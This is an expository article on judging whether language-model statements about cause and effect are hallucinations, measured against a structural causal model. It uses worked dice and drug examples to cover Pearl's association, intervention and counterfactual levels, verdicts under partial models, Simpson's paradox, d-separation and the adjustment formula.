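# Defining language-model hallucination relative to a structural causal model

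## What a structural causal model is and the three kinds of claim it can judge

Language models write a lot about causes and effects, and their sentences often leave open what kind of claim they make. For example, "With this drug, more patients recover" can be read in three ways. It can be an observation that, in a hospital's records, recovery is more common among patients who took the drug than among those who did not. It can be a prediction about an action, that more patients would recover if doctors gave everyone the drug than if they gave it to no one. Or it can be a claim about past patients, that some who took the drug and recovered would have stayed ill without it. One of these claims can be true while another is false. If doctors give the drug only to their mildest cases, for instance, recovery will be more common among patients who took it even if the drug does nothing.

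"Hallucination" usually means language-model output that reads well but is false. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call it "confident, plausible falsehoods". In their example, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong meaning for the abbreviation PGGB.

To call a sentence false, we need something to check it against. A reference work is enough for an abbreviation. Checking the sentence about the drug requires a reference that covers actions nobody has taken and outcomes nobody saw, and a structural causal model (SCM) covers both. Whether a claim is a hallucination relative to a given SCM then depends on whether the SCM supports the claim, contradicts it, leaves it undetermined, or lacks the variables to address it.

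### Variables, equations and noise

An SCM is a set of equations for some domain, one for each quantity that the model explains, giving that quantity in terms of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The equations give a high flame and well-done meat when the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill.

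Each equation has an effect on the left and its direct causes on the right, and it works in one direction only. The last equation could be solved algebraically for Flame, but the result would make no sense as a causal claim, since cooking meat does not light a burner. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses an arrow, ←, meaning "takes the value", where the grill equations have an equals sign.

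The grill has no element of chance. Its flame also needs oxygen, but the model simply assumes that there is enough. Patients differ from one another in ways that no model lists, so a medical model needs room for variation from outside. The definition that Bareinboim and colleagues give has four parts:

- V, the variables that the model explains;
- U, the background variables or noise, whose values come from outside the model;
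- F, a set of equations, one for each variable in V, of the form Vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of Vᵢ (its "parents") and uᵢ for its noise;
- P(U), a probability distribution over the noise.

All the randomness in an SCM comes from its noise terms. Once every noise term has a value, written together as u, the equations determine the other variables one after another, as long as no variable is an indirect cause of itself. In a medical model, u can be thought of as one patient, or more exactly as everything about that patient that the model leaves out but that affects its variables. P(U) then describes how patients vary across the population, and Y(u) is the value of Y for patient u.

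The causal graph shows which variables depend directly on which others, with an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears on the right-hand side of Y's equation. In the grill's graph, Flame has arrows from Gas level and Igniter, and Meat cooked has arrows from Flame and Meat on. The graph contains strictly less information than the equations. For example, the arrow from Igniter to Flame doesn't show whether pressing the igniter raises or lowers the flame, or by how much. If there is no arrow from X to Y, X has no direct effect on Y in the model.

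Authors differ on whether two variables may share noise. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) defines the noise terms as independent of one another, while Bareinboim and colleagues allow them to overlap. Overlapping noise amounts to a hidden common cause, which many graphs show as a double-headed arrow. Two variables with a hidden common cause can rise and fall together even though neither affects the other.

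### Setting a variable from outside

We represent an action by replacing an equation. Suppose somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame burns low regardless of the knob and the igniter. The equation for Flame no longer describes what happens, so we replace it with Flame ← 1 and leave every other equation alone. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas knob stays at 3 because changes travel only from causes to effects. On the graph, the replacement removes every arrow pointing into Flame.

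We write this operation as do(Flame = 1), and the do-operator distinguishes an SCM from an ordinary statistical model. Conditioning on a low flame means looking only at the occasions when the flame happened to be low. The knob was probably low on those occasions too, but we learn nothing about the knob when we set the flame low ourselves.

Randomised trials do the same thing physically. Ordinarily, a patient's education, insurance and health all influence whether they take a drug for high blood pressure. In a trial, a coin flip decides instead, so those factors no longer affect who takes the drug. The coin flip replaces the equation for drug-taking, while the equations for everything downstream of the drug stay the same.

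### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) ties to seeing, doing and imagining. An example for seeing is "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" For doing, it is "If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?" For imagining, it is "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?"

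A complete SCM gives a numerical answer to every question of these kinds. A dice game from Bareinboim and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. Two dice show U₁ and U₂, but onlookers learn only the total, X ← U₁ + U₂, and the difference, Y ← U₁ − U₂. U₁ and U₂ are the noise variables, and each of the 36 possible throws has probability 1/36.

At level 1, association, the question is how likely Y = y is among the cases where X = x:

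P(Y = y | X = x) = (total probability of all u with X(u) = x and Y(u) = y) ÷ (total probability of all u with X(u) = x)

Only a pair of ones gives a total of 2, and their difference is 0, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1.

At level 2, intervention, one first replaces the equation for X by X ← x and then runs the altered model over the whole population. Write Yₓ(u) for the value that Y takes for u in the altered model. Then:

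P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = total probability of all u with Yₓ(u) = y

In the dice game, this is like someone announcing a total of 2 whatever the dice show. The announcement doesn't affect the dice, and six of the 36 possible throws are doubles, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6, the same as without the announcement.

At level 3, counterfactual, there is evidence about what actually happened, usually the actual values x′ and y′, and a supposition that departs from it:

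P(Yₓ = y | X = x′, Y = y′) = (total probability of all u with Yₓ(u) = y, X(u) = x′ and Y(u) = y′) ÷ (total probability of all u with X(u) = x′ and Y(u) = y′)

To judge a counterfactual claim, we keep only the values of u that could have produced the evidence and run the altered model on those. Suppose the total was 3, and we ask whether the difference would have been 0 had the announcer called out 2 instead. A total of 3 takes a one and a two, so the difference was 1 or −1. A false announcement would not have changed it, so the probability is 0. The probability of a difference of 0 with a total of 2 is therefore 1 if we see the total, 1/6 if we set it, and 0 if we imagine setting it after a throw that came to 3.

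Tense is a rough guide to whether a question belongs to level 2 or level 3. As *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* points out, interventional questions (level 2) mostly look forward to the results of an action, and counterfactual ones (level 3) look back on events that are over. But the wording can mislead, as an example in *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) shows. A short program has an input x and a hidden random number r. If we know what it returned when x was 1 and ask what it would have returned had x been 3, we are asking a counterfactual question, because we have to work out from the first result what r could have been. If the question also states the value of r, we only have to run the program with new inputs, so the question is on level 2 even though it still says "would have". A claim is on level 3 when facts about the actual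 case bear on its hidden noise.

Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Sales records alone cannot show what doubling a price would do, and an experiment alone cannot show how the people it treated would have fared without treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a formal version of this rule. If an SCM is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over SCMs, the probability is zero that its lower-level facts determine all its higher-level ones. A table of observed frequencies, however large, is therefore not enough to judge everything a language model may write about a drug.

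### The drug example

A small medical model can serve as the reference for claims at all three levels. It has three binary variables. Z is 1 if the illness is severe and 0 if it is mild, X is 1 if the patient takes the drug, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers. Severity affects both whether the patient takes the drug and whether they recover, and the drug affects recovery, so the graph has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y.

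Half of all patients are severely ill: P(Z = 1) = 0.5. Doctors give the drug mainly to them, with P(X = 1 | Z = 1) = 0.8 against P(X = 1 | Z = 0) = 0.2. The chance of recovery, p(x, z), depends on the drug and on severity:

| | Mild illness (z = 0) | Severe illness (z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No drug (x = 0) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Drug (x = 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

To make an SCM out of these numbers, each variable needs an equation and a noise term. Let Uz, Ux and U be three independent random numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the probability of falling below 0.8, for example, is exactly 0.8. The equations are:

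- Z ← 1 if Uz is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise
- X ← 1 if Ux is below 0.8 (for a severely ill patient) or below 0.2 (for a mildly ill one), and 0 otherwise
- Y ← 1 if U is below p(X, Z), and 0 otherwise

For example, a patient with Uz = 0.3, Ux = 0.6 and U = 0.7 is severely ill, because 0.3 is below 0.5. The patient takes the drug, because 0.6 is below 0.8. A severely ill patient on the drug has a 0.5 chance of recovery, and 0.7 is not below 0.5, so this patient does not recover.

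The noise term U stands for everything else about a patient that affects recovery, such as age or general constitution, and patients with a low U recover easily. A patient's U stays the same whether or not they take the drug. The table determines only what share of each group recovers, while the rule about U also determines which patients recover. Claims about what would have happened to a particular patient depend on this additional information.

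The sentence "With this drug, more patients recover" now has three exact versions. As an observation, it means that P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is greater than P(Y = 1 | X = 0). As a prediction about an action, it means that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is greater than P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). As a claim about patients whose illness is over, it means that P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1) is greater than zero, where Y₀ is the outcome with X set to 0. In other words, some of the patients who took the drug and recovered would have stayed ill without it.

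### A model of the domain, and models of the language model

The equations above describe patients, an illness and a drug. They contain nothing about the language model that wrote the sentence, and judging the sentence requires no information about that language model. An SCM used this way is the reference model. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction more generally, between a "reference world model" that fixes what is true and a language model's internal picture of the world. The paper points out that a language model with an excellent internal picture may still make overconfident statements when it has only part of the information, and that one with a poor picture may avoid false statements by declining to answer.

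Tests of causal reasoning already use domain SCMs in this way. Each question in the main set of *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) comes with an SCM that fixes the right answer before any language model is given the question. Yu and Zhou can replace "smoking" and "cancer" with X₁ and X₂ throughout a question without changing the answer, because the answer depends on the equations and probabilities, not on the variables' names.

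Some research on hallucination uses a different sort of causal model, whose variables are the language model's internal states. *CausalGaze* (2026) builds a graph over those states to detect hallucinations, and *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) overwrites them one at a time to find which contribute to a wrong answer. Such a graph may help explain why a language model wrote a false sentence about a drug, but whether the sentence is false still depends on facts about the patients.

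## When a claim counts as inconsistent with a causal model

A claim is inconsistent with a causal model if it is false in every SCM that the model allows. If the model is a complete SCM, there is only one SCM to check. Usually we know less, for example a causal graph and a table of hospital records, so many SCMs fit what we know. A claim can then be true in some of these SCMs and false in others, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a language model that makes such a claim is hallucinating.

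No single text appears to state this definition for all three levels. Its general form comes from Liu and colleagues, and the formulas for the three levels from Bareinboim and colleagues. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) supplies the idea of a set of SCMs that all satisfy the same assumptions. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) comes close to combining them by limiting how often a language model's counterfactual answers may differ from an SCM's. However, its measure covers only level 3 and grades a whole set of answers rather than a single claim.

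The phrase "causal hallucination" has a narrower meaning in event causality identification, the task of deciding which events in a passage caused which others. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025) uses it for causal links that a language model invents because two events are related in meaning. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests this may happen because writers mark causes with expressions such as "lead to" and "therefore" but rarely mention that one event did not cause another. The survey lists neglect of causal relations as a separate failure. Both errors count as inconsistencies relative to an SCM. "The drug has no effect on recovery" contradicts the drug example, and so does "the drug makes the illness milder", since only noise affects severity in that model.

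### The general scheme

Liu and colleagues start with an example in which a prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and a language model, asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but one who studies general knowledge might disagree because the answer is true.

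To settle such cases, Liu and colleagues ask testers to specify a reference world model, a view function, a conflict policy and a truth function. The reference world model has three parts of its own: states, histories and rules. An SCM can fill each place:

| Part of the scheme | What it fixes | With an SCM as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| States | The ways the world could be | Values for all the variables, including the noise |
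| Histories | Instructions, dialogue and logs | The question, with any facts it gives about a case |
| Rules | Which states and histories can go together | The equations, with some replaced if the claim is about an action |
| View function | What the language model can see | For example, hospital records but not the equations |
| Conflict policy | Which source prevails if sources disagree | The SCM prevails over the prompt and over anything learned in training |
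| Truth function | Whether a claim is true, false or unknown | The formulas for the three levels |

Checking a claim about probabilities requires P(U), the distribution of the noise. The scheme has no separate place for P(U), but Liu and colleagues let the reference include whatever the truth function needs, so P(U) can be listed there with the equations.

Under their definition, an output is a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is false, regardless of what information the language model had. In one of their examples, a language model given no documents names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Jon Fosse won it, so the answer is a hallucination. Likewise, a language model can hallucinate relative to equations it was never given.

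Suppose a language model correctly states that a drug raises the chance of recovery, then advises a patient who wants to recover not to take it. Liu and colleagues would class this bad advice as a planning error rather than a hallucination, because the description of the world is right and only the choice of action is wrong.

They also note that testers still have to decide how to divide a text into claims and which source to trust when sources disagree, and that hedged claims may need their own rules. They add that no complete reference exists for questions about the world at large, so a test has to use a bounded one, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. The test then measures agreement with that reference rather than truth. Testing against an SCM has the same limitation, because a claim can agree with a mistaken SCM and still be false of real patients.

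### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a language model writes this about the drug example: "About 90% of mildly ill patients who take the drug recover, and giving it to severely ill patients improves their chances." Checking this takes four steps.

1. Split the output into atomic claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the rest. Here there are two, one about mildly ill patients and one about severely ill ones.
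2. Give each claim a level, a query, and an asserted value or direction. The first claim is on level 1, its query is P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = 0), and its value is 0.9. The second is on level 2. It compares P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1), Z = 1) with P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0), Z = 1), and asserts that the first is larger.
3. Evaluate the queries in the reference model. The first comes to 0.9, and the other two to 0.5 and 0.4.
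4. Compare the results with what the output asserts. Both claims are supported.

The second step requires the most judgement. Some wordings clearly fit one level. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives "What if we ban cigarettes?" as an example of the second level and "Would Kennedy be alive had Oswald not shot him?" as an example of the third. If the wording fits more than one level, as with "With this drug, more patients recover", the checker has to choose a reading from the context or evaluate each one.

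Numerical claims also need a tolerance. Let v be the value that the output asserts, ε the largest error we accept, and P_M a probability computed in the SCM M. The claim is true in M if

- at level 1, |P_M(Y = y | X = x) − v| ≤ ε
- at level 2, |P_M(Y = y | do(X = x)) − v| ≤ ε
- at level 3, |P_M(Yₓ = y | X = x′, Y = y′) − v| ≤ ε

The checker should set the tolerance based on the wording, before looking at the answer. "About 87%" in place of "about 90%" would pass with a tolerance of 0.05 but fail with one of 0.01. For a claim about direction, such as "improves their chances", we check the sign of a difference instead.

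More complicated claims work the same way. The formal languages of Bareinboim and colleagues allow any inequality between sums and products of probabilities, and any combination of such inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Every sentence in these languages is either true or false in a given SCM. For instance, "The drug helps severely ill patients as much as mildly ill ones" is true in the drug example, where the drug adds 0.1 to the chance of recovery in both groups.

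To get from truth in one SCM to a verdict, take the set of all SCMs that fit the reference model. There must be at least one, or the reference contradicts itself. A claim is then

- **supported** if it is true in every SCM in the set;
- **contradicted** if it is true in none of them;
- **undetermined** if it is true in some and false in others;
- **out of scope** if it uses a variable that the reference model lacks.

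Liu and colleagues' "unknown" covers both undetermined and out-of-scope claims. Better data may settle an undetermined claim, but in the drug example, "the drug causes nausea" stays out of scope until someone adds a variable for nausea to the model.

If the reference is a complete SCM, the set has only one member, so every in-scope claim about probabilities is either supported or contradicted. "Unsupported" then means the same as "inconsistent" for these claims. The two terms differ only when the reference is a partial model.

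### When many SCMs fit

Chen and Du note that the true SCM is almost never fully specified in practice. A small example shows what this does to the verdicts. Suppose that half of the patients in a hospital's records took a treatment (X = 1), half recovered (Y = 1), and the two were unrelated, so that each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the patients. Let U₁ and U₂ be two fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. Bareinboim and colleagues give two SCMs that would produce exactly these records, A and B below, and it is easy to add a third:

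- Model A: X ← U₁, and Y ← U₂.
- Model B: X ← 1 if U₁ = U₂, and 0 otherwise. Y ← 1 if U₁ = 1, or if X and U₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise.
- Model C: X ← U₁. Y ← 1 if X = U₂, and 0 otherwise.

In model A the treatment does nothing. In model B it helps only patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, and these patients never take it, so the records show no benefit. In model C half of the patients recover only with the treatment and the other half only without it, and the two effects cancel out.

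| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery among treated patients, P(Y = 1 \| X = 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Recovery if everyone took the treatment, P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a treated patient who stayed ill would have recovered untreated, P(Y₀ = 1 \| X = 1, Y = 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the records are our whole reference model, "half of the treated patients recovered" is supported. "More than half would recover if everyone took the treatment" is undetermined, because it is true in model B and false in the other two. This is usual, since a theorem shows that lower-level facts almost never determine all higher-level ones. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) extends the point to causal models built from neural networks.

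Even so, the records settle some claims about treating everyone. A quarter of the patients took the treatment and recovered, and another quarter took it and stayed ill. Both groups would have had the same outcomes if everyone had been treated. This follows from what *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) calls the consistency condition, which says that setting a variable to the value it already had changes nothing. The recovery rate with everyone treated must therefore lie between 1/4 and 3/4. "At least a fifth would recover" is supported and "nine in ten would recover" is contradicted, although the exact rate is not identifiable. A verdict requires the claim to be true in all the SCMs or false in all of them, but the rate can differ between them.

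Now suppose we learn that the hospital assigned the treatment at random, independently of everything else that affects recovery. This rules out model B, in which the same two coins influence both treatment and recovery. In every remaining SCM, the recovery rate if everyone were treated equals the rate among treated patients, which is 1/2. The claim "More than half would recover" was undetermined and is now contradicted, although the records are the same.

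According to Chen and Du, the causal graph and the observational data together settle every level 2 claim if the noise terms are independent, but only some if there are hidden common causes. Level 3 claims can remain open even with independent noise. For example, models A and C both fit the randomised trial but imply opposite answers about the treated patient who stayed ill. Further trials that set X would not help, because both models predict the same results for all of them. Only information about the equations themselves can distinguish the two models. Chen and Du also identify two classes of SCMs in which every counterfactual question has a single answer under suitable assumptions.

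### The strict and the broad reading

A language model with the results of this trial in its prompt might write, about a treated patient who stayed ill, "Without the treatment, she would have recovered." This claim is undetermined, so it is not a hallucination on the strict reading, which counts only contradicted claims. It is one on the broad reading, because it states as fact something the reference leaves open.

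Liu and colleagues illustrate their strict definition with Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film. The language model has a document stating that Freedonia is fictional and has no capital, but it names a capital and adds that the country has two million inhabitants. Naming a capital makes the output a hallucination. The population claim does not count as an inconsistency because the truth function returns "unknown" for it.

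An undetermined claim may be true, which is one reason to prefer the strict reading. The patient may have been one of those who recover only without the treatment. The language model may also have learned something relevant from studies that the reference omits. The broad reading also makes the number of hallucinations depend on how much the reference contains. If the reference contained only a causal graph and no data, nearly every numerical statement about the drug would count as a hallucination, including the correct ones.

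However, a guess does not count as inconsistent under the strict reading. Suppose one output states that the patient would have recovered without the treatment, and another states that she would not have. One of them must be false, yet the strict reading counts neither. Some tests of causal reasoning already treat this kind of guess as an error. *CausalT5k* (2026) labels counterfactual claims as valid, invalid or conditional, where "conditional" means that the structure does not determine an answer. According to the paper, a language model that answers yes or no in such a case has replaced counterfactual reasoning with a plausible story. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) has a third label at every level: "ambiguous" for association and intervention, and "conditional" for counterfactuals.

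The choice between the broad and strict readings should depend on what information the language model had. If the prompt contains the whole reference and asks what follows from it, the broad reading is more suitable, since an undetermined claim does not follow from the prompt. If the language model answers from general knowledge and the reference is just what the checker has available, the strict reading is safer. In either case, a checker can report undetermined claims separately.

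Hedging complicates this because it changes what a sentence claims. Liu and colleagues treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims, and their definition covers the second only if it includes something testable, such as "70% likely". With an SCM as the reference, a percentage can mean two things. "A treated patient has a 50% chance of recovery" describes how outcomes vary across patients, and the formulas apply to it directly. "It is 70% likely that the treatment raises the recovery rate" can instead express confidence that the treatment raises the rate in the true SCM. A partial model specifies which SCMs are possible but not how probable each one is, so we can't use it to confirm or refute the 70%.

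We can read "the treatment may raise the recovery rate" as the claim that the treatment raises the rate in at least one SCM that fits the evidence. This is correct given the records alone. It is false once we learn that the hospital assigned the treatment at random, because the treatment does not raise the rate in any of the remaining SCMs. The same is true of "the evidence does not show whether the treatment raises the recovery rate". A hedged claim can therefore be a hallucination, even on the strict reading.

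### Claims about one case, and claims taken together

A complete SCM settles claims about probabilities, but it usually leaves open what happened to a particular patient. In the drug example, half of the severely ill patients who take the drug recover, but the SCM does not give any one patient's noise term U. The SCM therefore leaves "This patient recovered" undetermined until we add evidence such as the patient's medical record. Liu and colleagues make a similar point with chess, one of the settings in their HalluWorld benchmark. Whether White can capture Black's queen in one move depends on the position of the pieces as well as the rules.

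As with counterfactual claims, we keep only the noise values that could have produced the evidence. The claim is supported if it is true for all of these values in every SCM that fits, contradicted if it is true for none of them in any SCM that fits, and undetermined otherwise.

The equations alone can sometimes contradict a claim about a particular case. In the grill model, "the meat was well done although the flame was off" is false whether or not the meat was on the grill, because Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on. In the drug example, every combination of severity, treatment and recovery occurs in some patients, so only evidence about a particular patient can contradict a claim about what actually happened to that patient.

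Checking claims one at a time can also miss conflicts between them. Suppose we have the hospital records but no information about how patients came to be treated. The claims "more than half would recover if everyone took the treatment" and "the hospital assigned the treatment at random" are each undetermined, but no SCM that fits the records makes both true. Claims about a single patient can conflict in the same way. It may be true that she took a drug, that she stayed ill, or that she would recover if she took it, but by the consistency condition the three cannot all be true of the same patient on the same occasion.

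We therefore also need to check whether at least one SCM that fits, with one set of noise values for each case the output describes, makes all the output's claims true together. If none does, at least one claim is false, even if we cannot tell which. The output then hallucinates on the strict reading too, because the combined claim is contradicted. This check is unnecessary for claims about probabilities in a complete SCM, since claims that are each true in the same SCM are also true together.

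## Associational and interventional claims

Take 1,000 patients who match the drug example exactly. Of the 500 severely ill patients, 400 take the drug, and of the 500 mildly ill ones, 100 do. The recovery rates in the model then give these records:

| | Mild illness | Severe illness | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 90 of 100 recover (90%) | 200 of 400 recover (50%) | 290 of 500 recover (58%) |
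| No drug | 320 of 400 recover (80%) | 40 of 100 recover (40%) | 360 of 500 recover (72%) |

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.58 and P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.72. These probabilities support "treated patients recover less often than untreated patients" as a level 1 claim.

Yet treated patients recover more often among both the mildly ill and the severely ill. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs in real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* cites early Covid-19 figures in which the fatality rate was higher in Italy overall but higher in China within every age group. The verdict on a level 1 claim therefore depends on which cases it covers. If a language model shortens "among mildly ill patients, those who take the drug recover more often" by dropping the first four words, it turns a supported claim into a contradicted one.

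### What a graph can refute without numbers

A checker who has only the causal graph cannot calculate the 58%. But d-separation can show from the graph that two variables are unrelated, which is enough to refute some claims.

A path between two variables is any series of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Each variable along the way sits in one of three arrangements:

- a chain, A → B → C
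- a fork, A ← B → C
- a collider, A → B ← C

Chains and forks transmit association unless we hold B fixed, which means comparing only cases with the same value of B. Colliders transmit no association until we hold fixed B or something that B affects. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) says that a set of variables S blocks a path if the path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider with neither its middle variable nor any of that variable's direct or indirect effects in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S in every SCM with that graph.

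The drug example's graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so nothing d-separates any two of them. The graph alone therefore cannot refute any level 1 claim about severity, treatment and recovery.

We can extend the example with the price of the drug, W, which affects only whether a patient takes it. This adds one arrow to the graph, W → X. Half of the patients face a high price and half a low one, regardless of how ill they are. At the high price, 70% of severely ill patients and 10% of mildly ill ones take the drug. At the low price, 90% and 30% do. The averages are still 80% and 20%, so the records above stay the same.

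| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, among all patients | 50% | 50% |
| Severely ill, among treated patients | 87.5% | 75% |

Price and severity are independent overall because both paths between them, W → X ← Z and W → X → Y ← Z, contain a collider. When we look only at treated patients, we condition on X, which opens the first path. Few mildly ill patients take the drug at the high price, so the patients who take it at that price are mostly severely ill.

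The graph therefore contradicts "patients who face a high price are more often severely ill", whatever the numbers are. The same claim is true of treated patients in this example. The graph also contradicts the level 2 claim "a lower price would make patients less ill", because following the arrows from price never leads to severity.

The graph also implies that price is independent of recovery among patients with the same severity and treatment. If we hold only treatment fixed, the two are related. Among treated patients, 55% recover at the high price and 60% at the low price. If a language model attributed this gap to expensive pills working less well, its output would contradict the graph, because the gap comes entirely from severity.

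### Why a graph does not imply dependence

An arrow permits an association but does not guarantee one. Suppose the drug worked much better for severely ill patients, raising their recovery rate from 40% to 67.5%. Then 72% of treated patients would recover (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.675), the same percentage as among untreated patients. The drug would help both groups and the graph would be the same, but the overall records would show no association between treatment and recovery.

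The faithfulness assumption rules out such cases. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) defines it as requiring that every independence in the data follow from d-separation in the graph. In the paper's example of a violation, X affects Z both directly and through Y, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The verdict on a claim can depend on what the reference model assumes. If the reference model is only the graph that includes price, the claim "patients are less likely to take the drug at the high price" is undetermined, and so is the weaker claim that price and drug-taking are associated. If the reference model also assumes faithfulness, the weaker claim is supported, but the direction of the association is still undetermined.

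The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero. But *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) points out that real samples are finite, and a statistical test with a margin of error cannot distinguish an exact cancellation from a near-cancellation, which is much more common. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) goes further and describes systems that violate faithfulness robustly. For example, cold weather affects the temperature of a heated room, but the better the thermostat works, the less the recorded temperatures vary with the weather. Similarly, a doctor who raises the dose until the symptoms settle may hide the effect of severity. It is therefore safer to state faithfulness explicitly in the reference than to assume it silently.

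### What would happen if everyone took the drug

For a level 2 claim, we replace the equation for X with X ← 1 and leave the others alone. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016), a textbook chapter, derives the result from two things that this replacement doesn't change. The share of severely ill patients stays the same because the drug does not affect severity. The recovery rate for each combination of treatment and severity also stays the same, because the equation for Y is still in force. The only change is that severity no longer influences who takes the drug. Averaging over the whole population then gives the adjustment formula:

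P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

For the drug example:

- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70
- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60

The drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points. The observed 58% is an average of the same two recovery rates, 90% and 50%, but with different weights, because only 20% of treated patients are mildly ill, compared with 50% of all patients.

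"Treated patients recover less often" is therefore supported and "the drug lowers recovery" is contradicted, although both rest on the same 1,000 records. We could have refuted the second claim without calculating the 70% and 60%, by using the "sure-thing" theorem cited in Pearl's *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013): an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup makes it more likely overall, provided the action does not change the subgroups' relative sizes.

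Severity is the right variable to adjust for because it satisfies the back-door criterion. A back-door path from X to Y is one that starts with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y. A set of variables meets the criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that X affects. Price fails the criterion because it leaves the path through severity open. Adjusting for price instead of severity gives recovery rates of 57.5% with the drug and 72.5% without it, which are even further from the truth than the raw figures. The claim "After controlling for other factors, the drug lowers recovery" is therefore still contradicted if it is about the drug's effect and price was the only factor controlled for.

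Adjusting for more variables can also make an estimate worse. In one of Pearl's graphs, the third variable is a collider, meaning that two hidden causes both affect it. One of these causes also affects treatment, and the other also affects recovery. In this graph, the raw comparison of treated and untreated patients is correct, and adjusting for the third variable makes it wrong.

### Identifiability and the do-calculus

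The adjustment formula used the graph and the records but not the equations. We never needed to know how a patient's noise term determines recovery. A quantity that can be worked out in this way is identifiable. In Pearl and Bareinboim's definition, a query Q is identifiable under a set of assumptions if, for any two complete SCMs M₁ and M₂ that satisfy them,

P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

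where P(M) is the distribution of the observed variables in M. In the drug example, the assumptions are those in the graph, including independent noise. Any two SCMs with this graph that produce the same records also agree on the 70%.

Identifiability affects which of the four verdicts a claim can receive. If a query is identifiable and we know the distribution of the observed variables, every claim about its value is either supported or contradicted. If the query is not identifiable, some claims about it can be undetermined. We can usually tell from the graph alone whether a query is identifiable.

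*On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) makes the standard assumption that every combination of observed values has some chance of occurring. This assumption would fail if doctors never gave the drug to mildly ill patients. The records would then contain no recovery rate for treated mild cases, which the formula needs, and we could conclude only that between 25% and 75% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug.

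The back-door criterion covers only some identifiable queries. The do-calculus is a more general method, consisting of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. Each rule applies only if a particular d-separation holds in a graph from which we have removed certain arrows. In plain terms:

- Rule 1 lets us add or drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome.
- Rule 2 lets us replace do(X = x) with the observation X = x if no back-door path between X and the outcome is open.
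- Rule 3 lets us add or drop an action that has no effect on the outcome.

The aim is to reach an expression without any do, which we can then calculate from records. For the drug example this takes three steps:

1. Ordinary probability theory gives P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x)).
2. Rule 3 turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z). If we remove the arrow into X, the only path left between X and Z is X → Y ← Z, which the collider blocks.
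3. Rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z). If we remove the arrow out of X, the only path left between X and Y is X ← Z → Y, which Z blocks.

The result is again the adjustment formula. Programs can search for such derivations, as in *Causal Effect Identification from Multiple Incomplete Data Sources* (2019).

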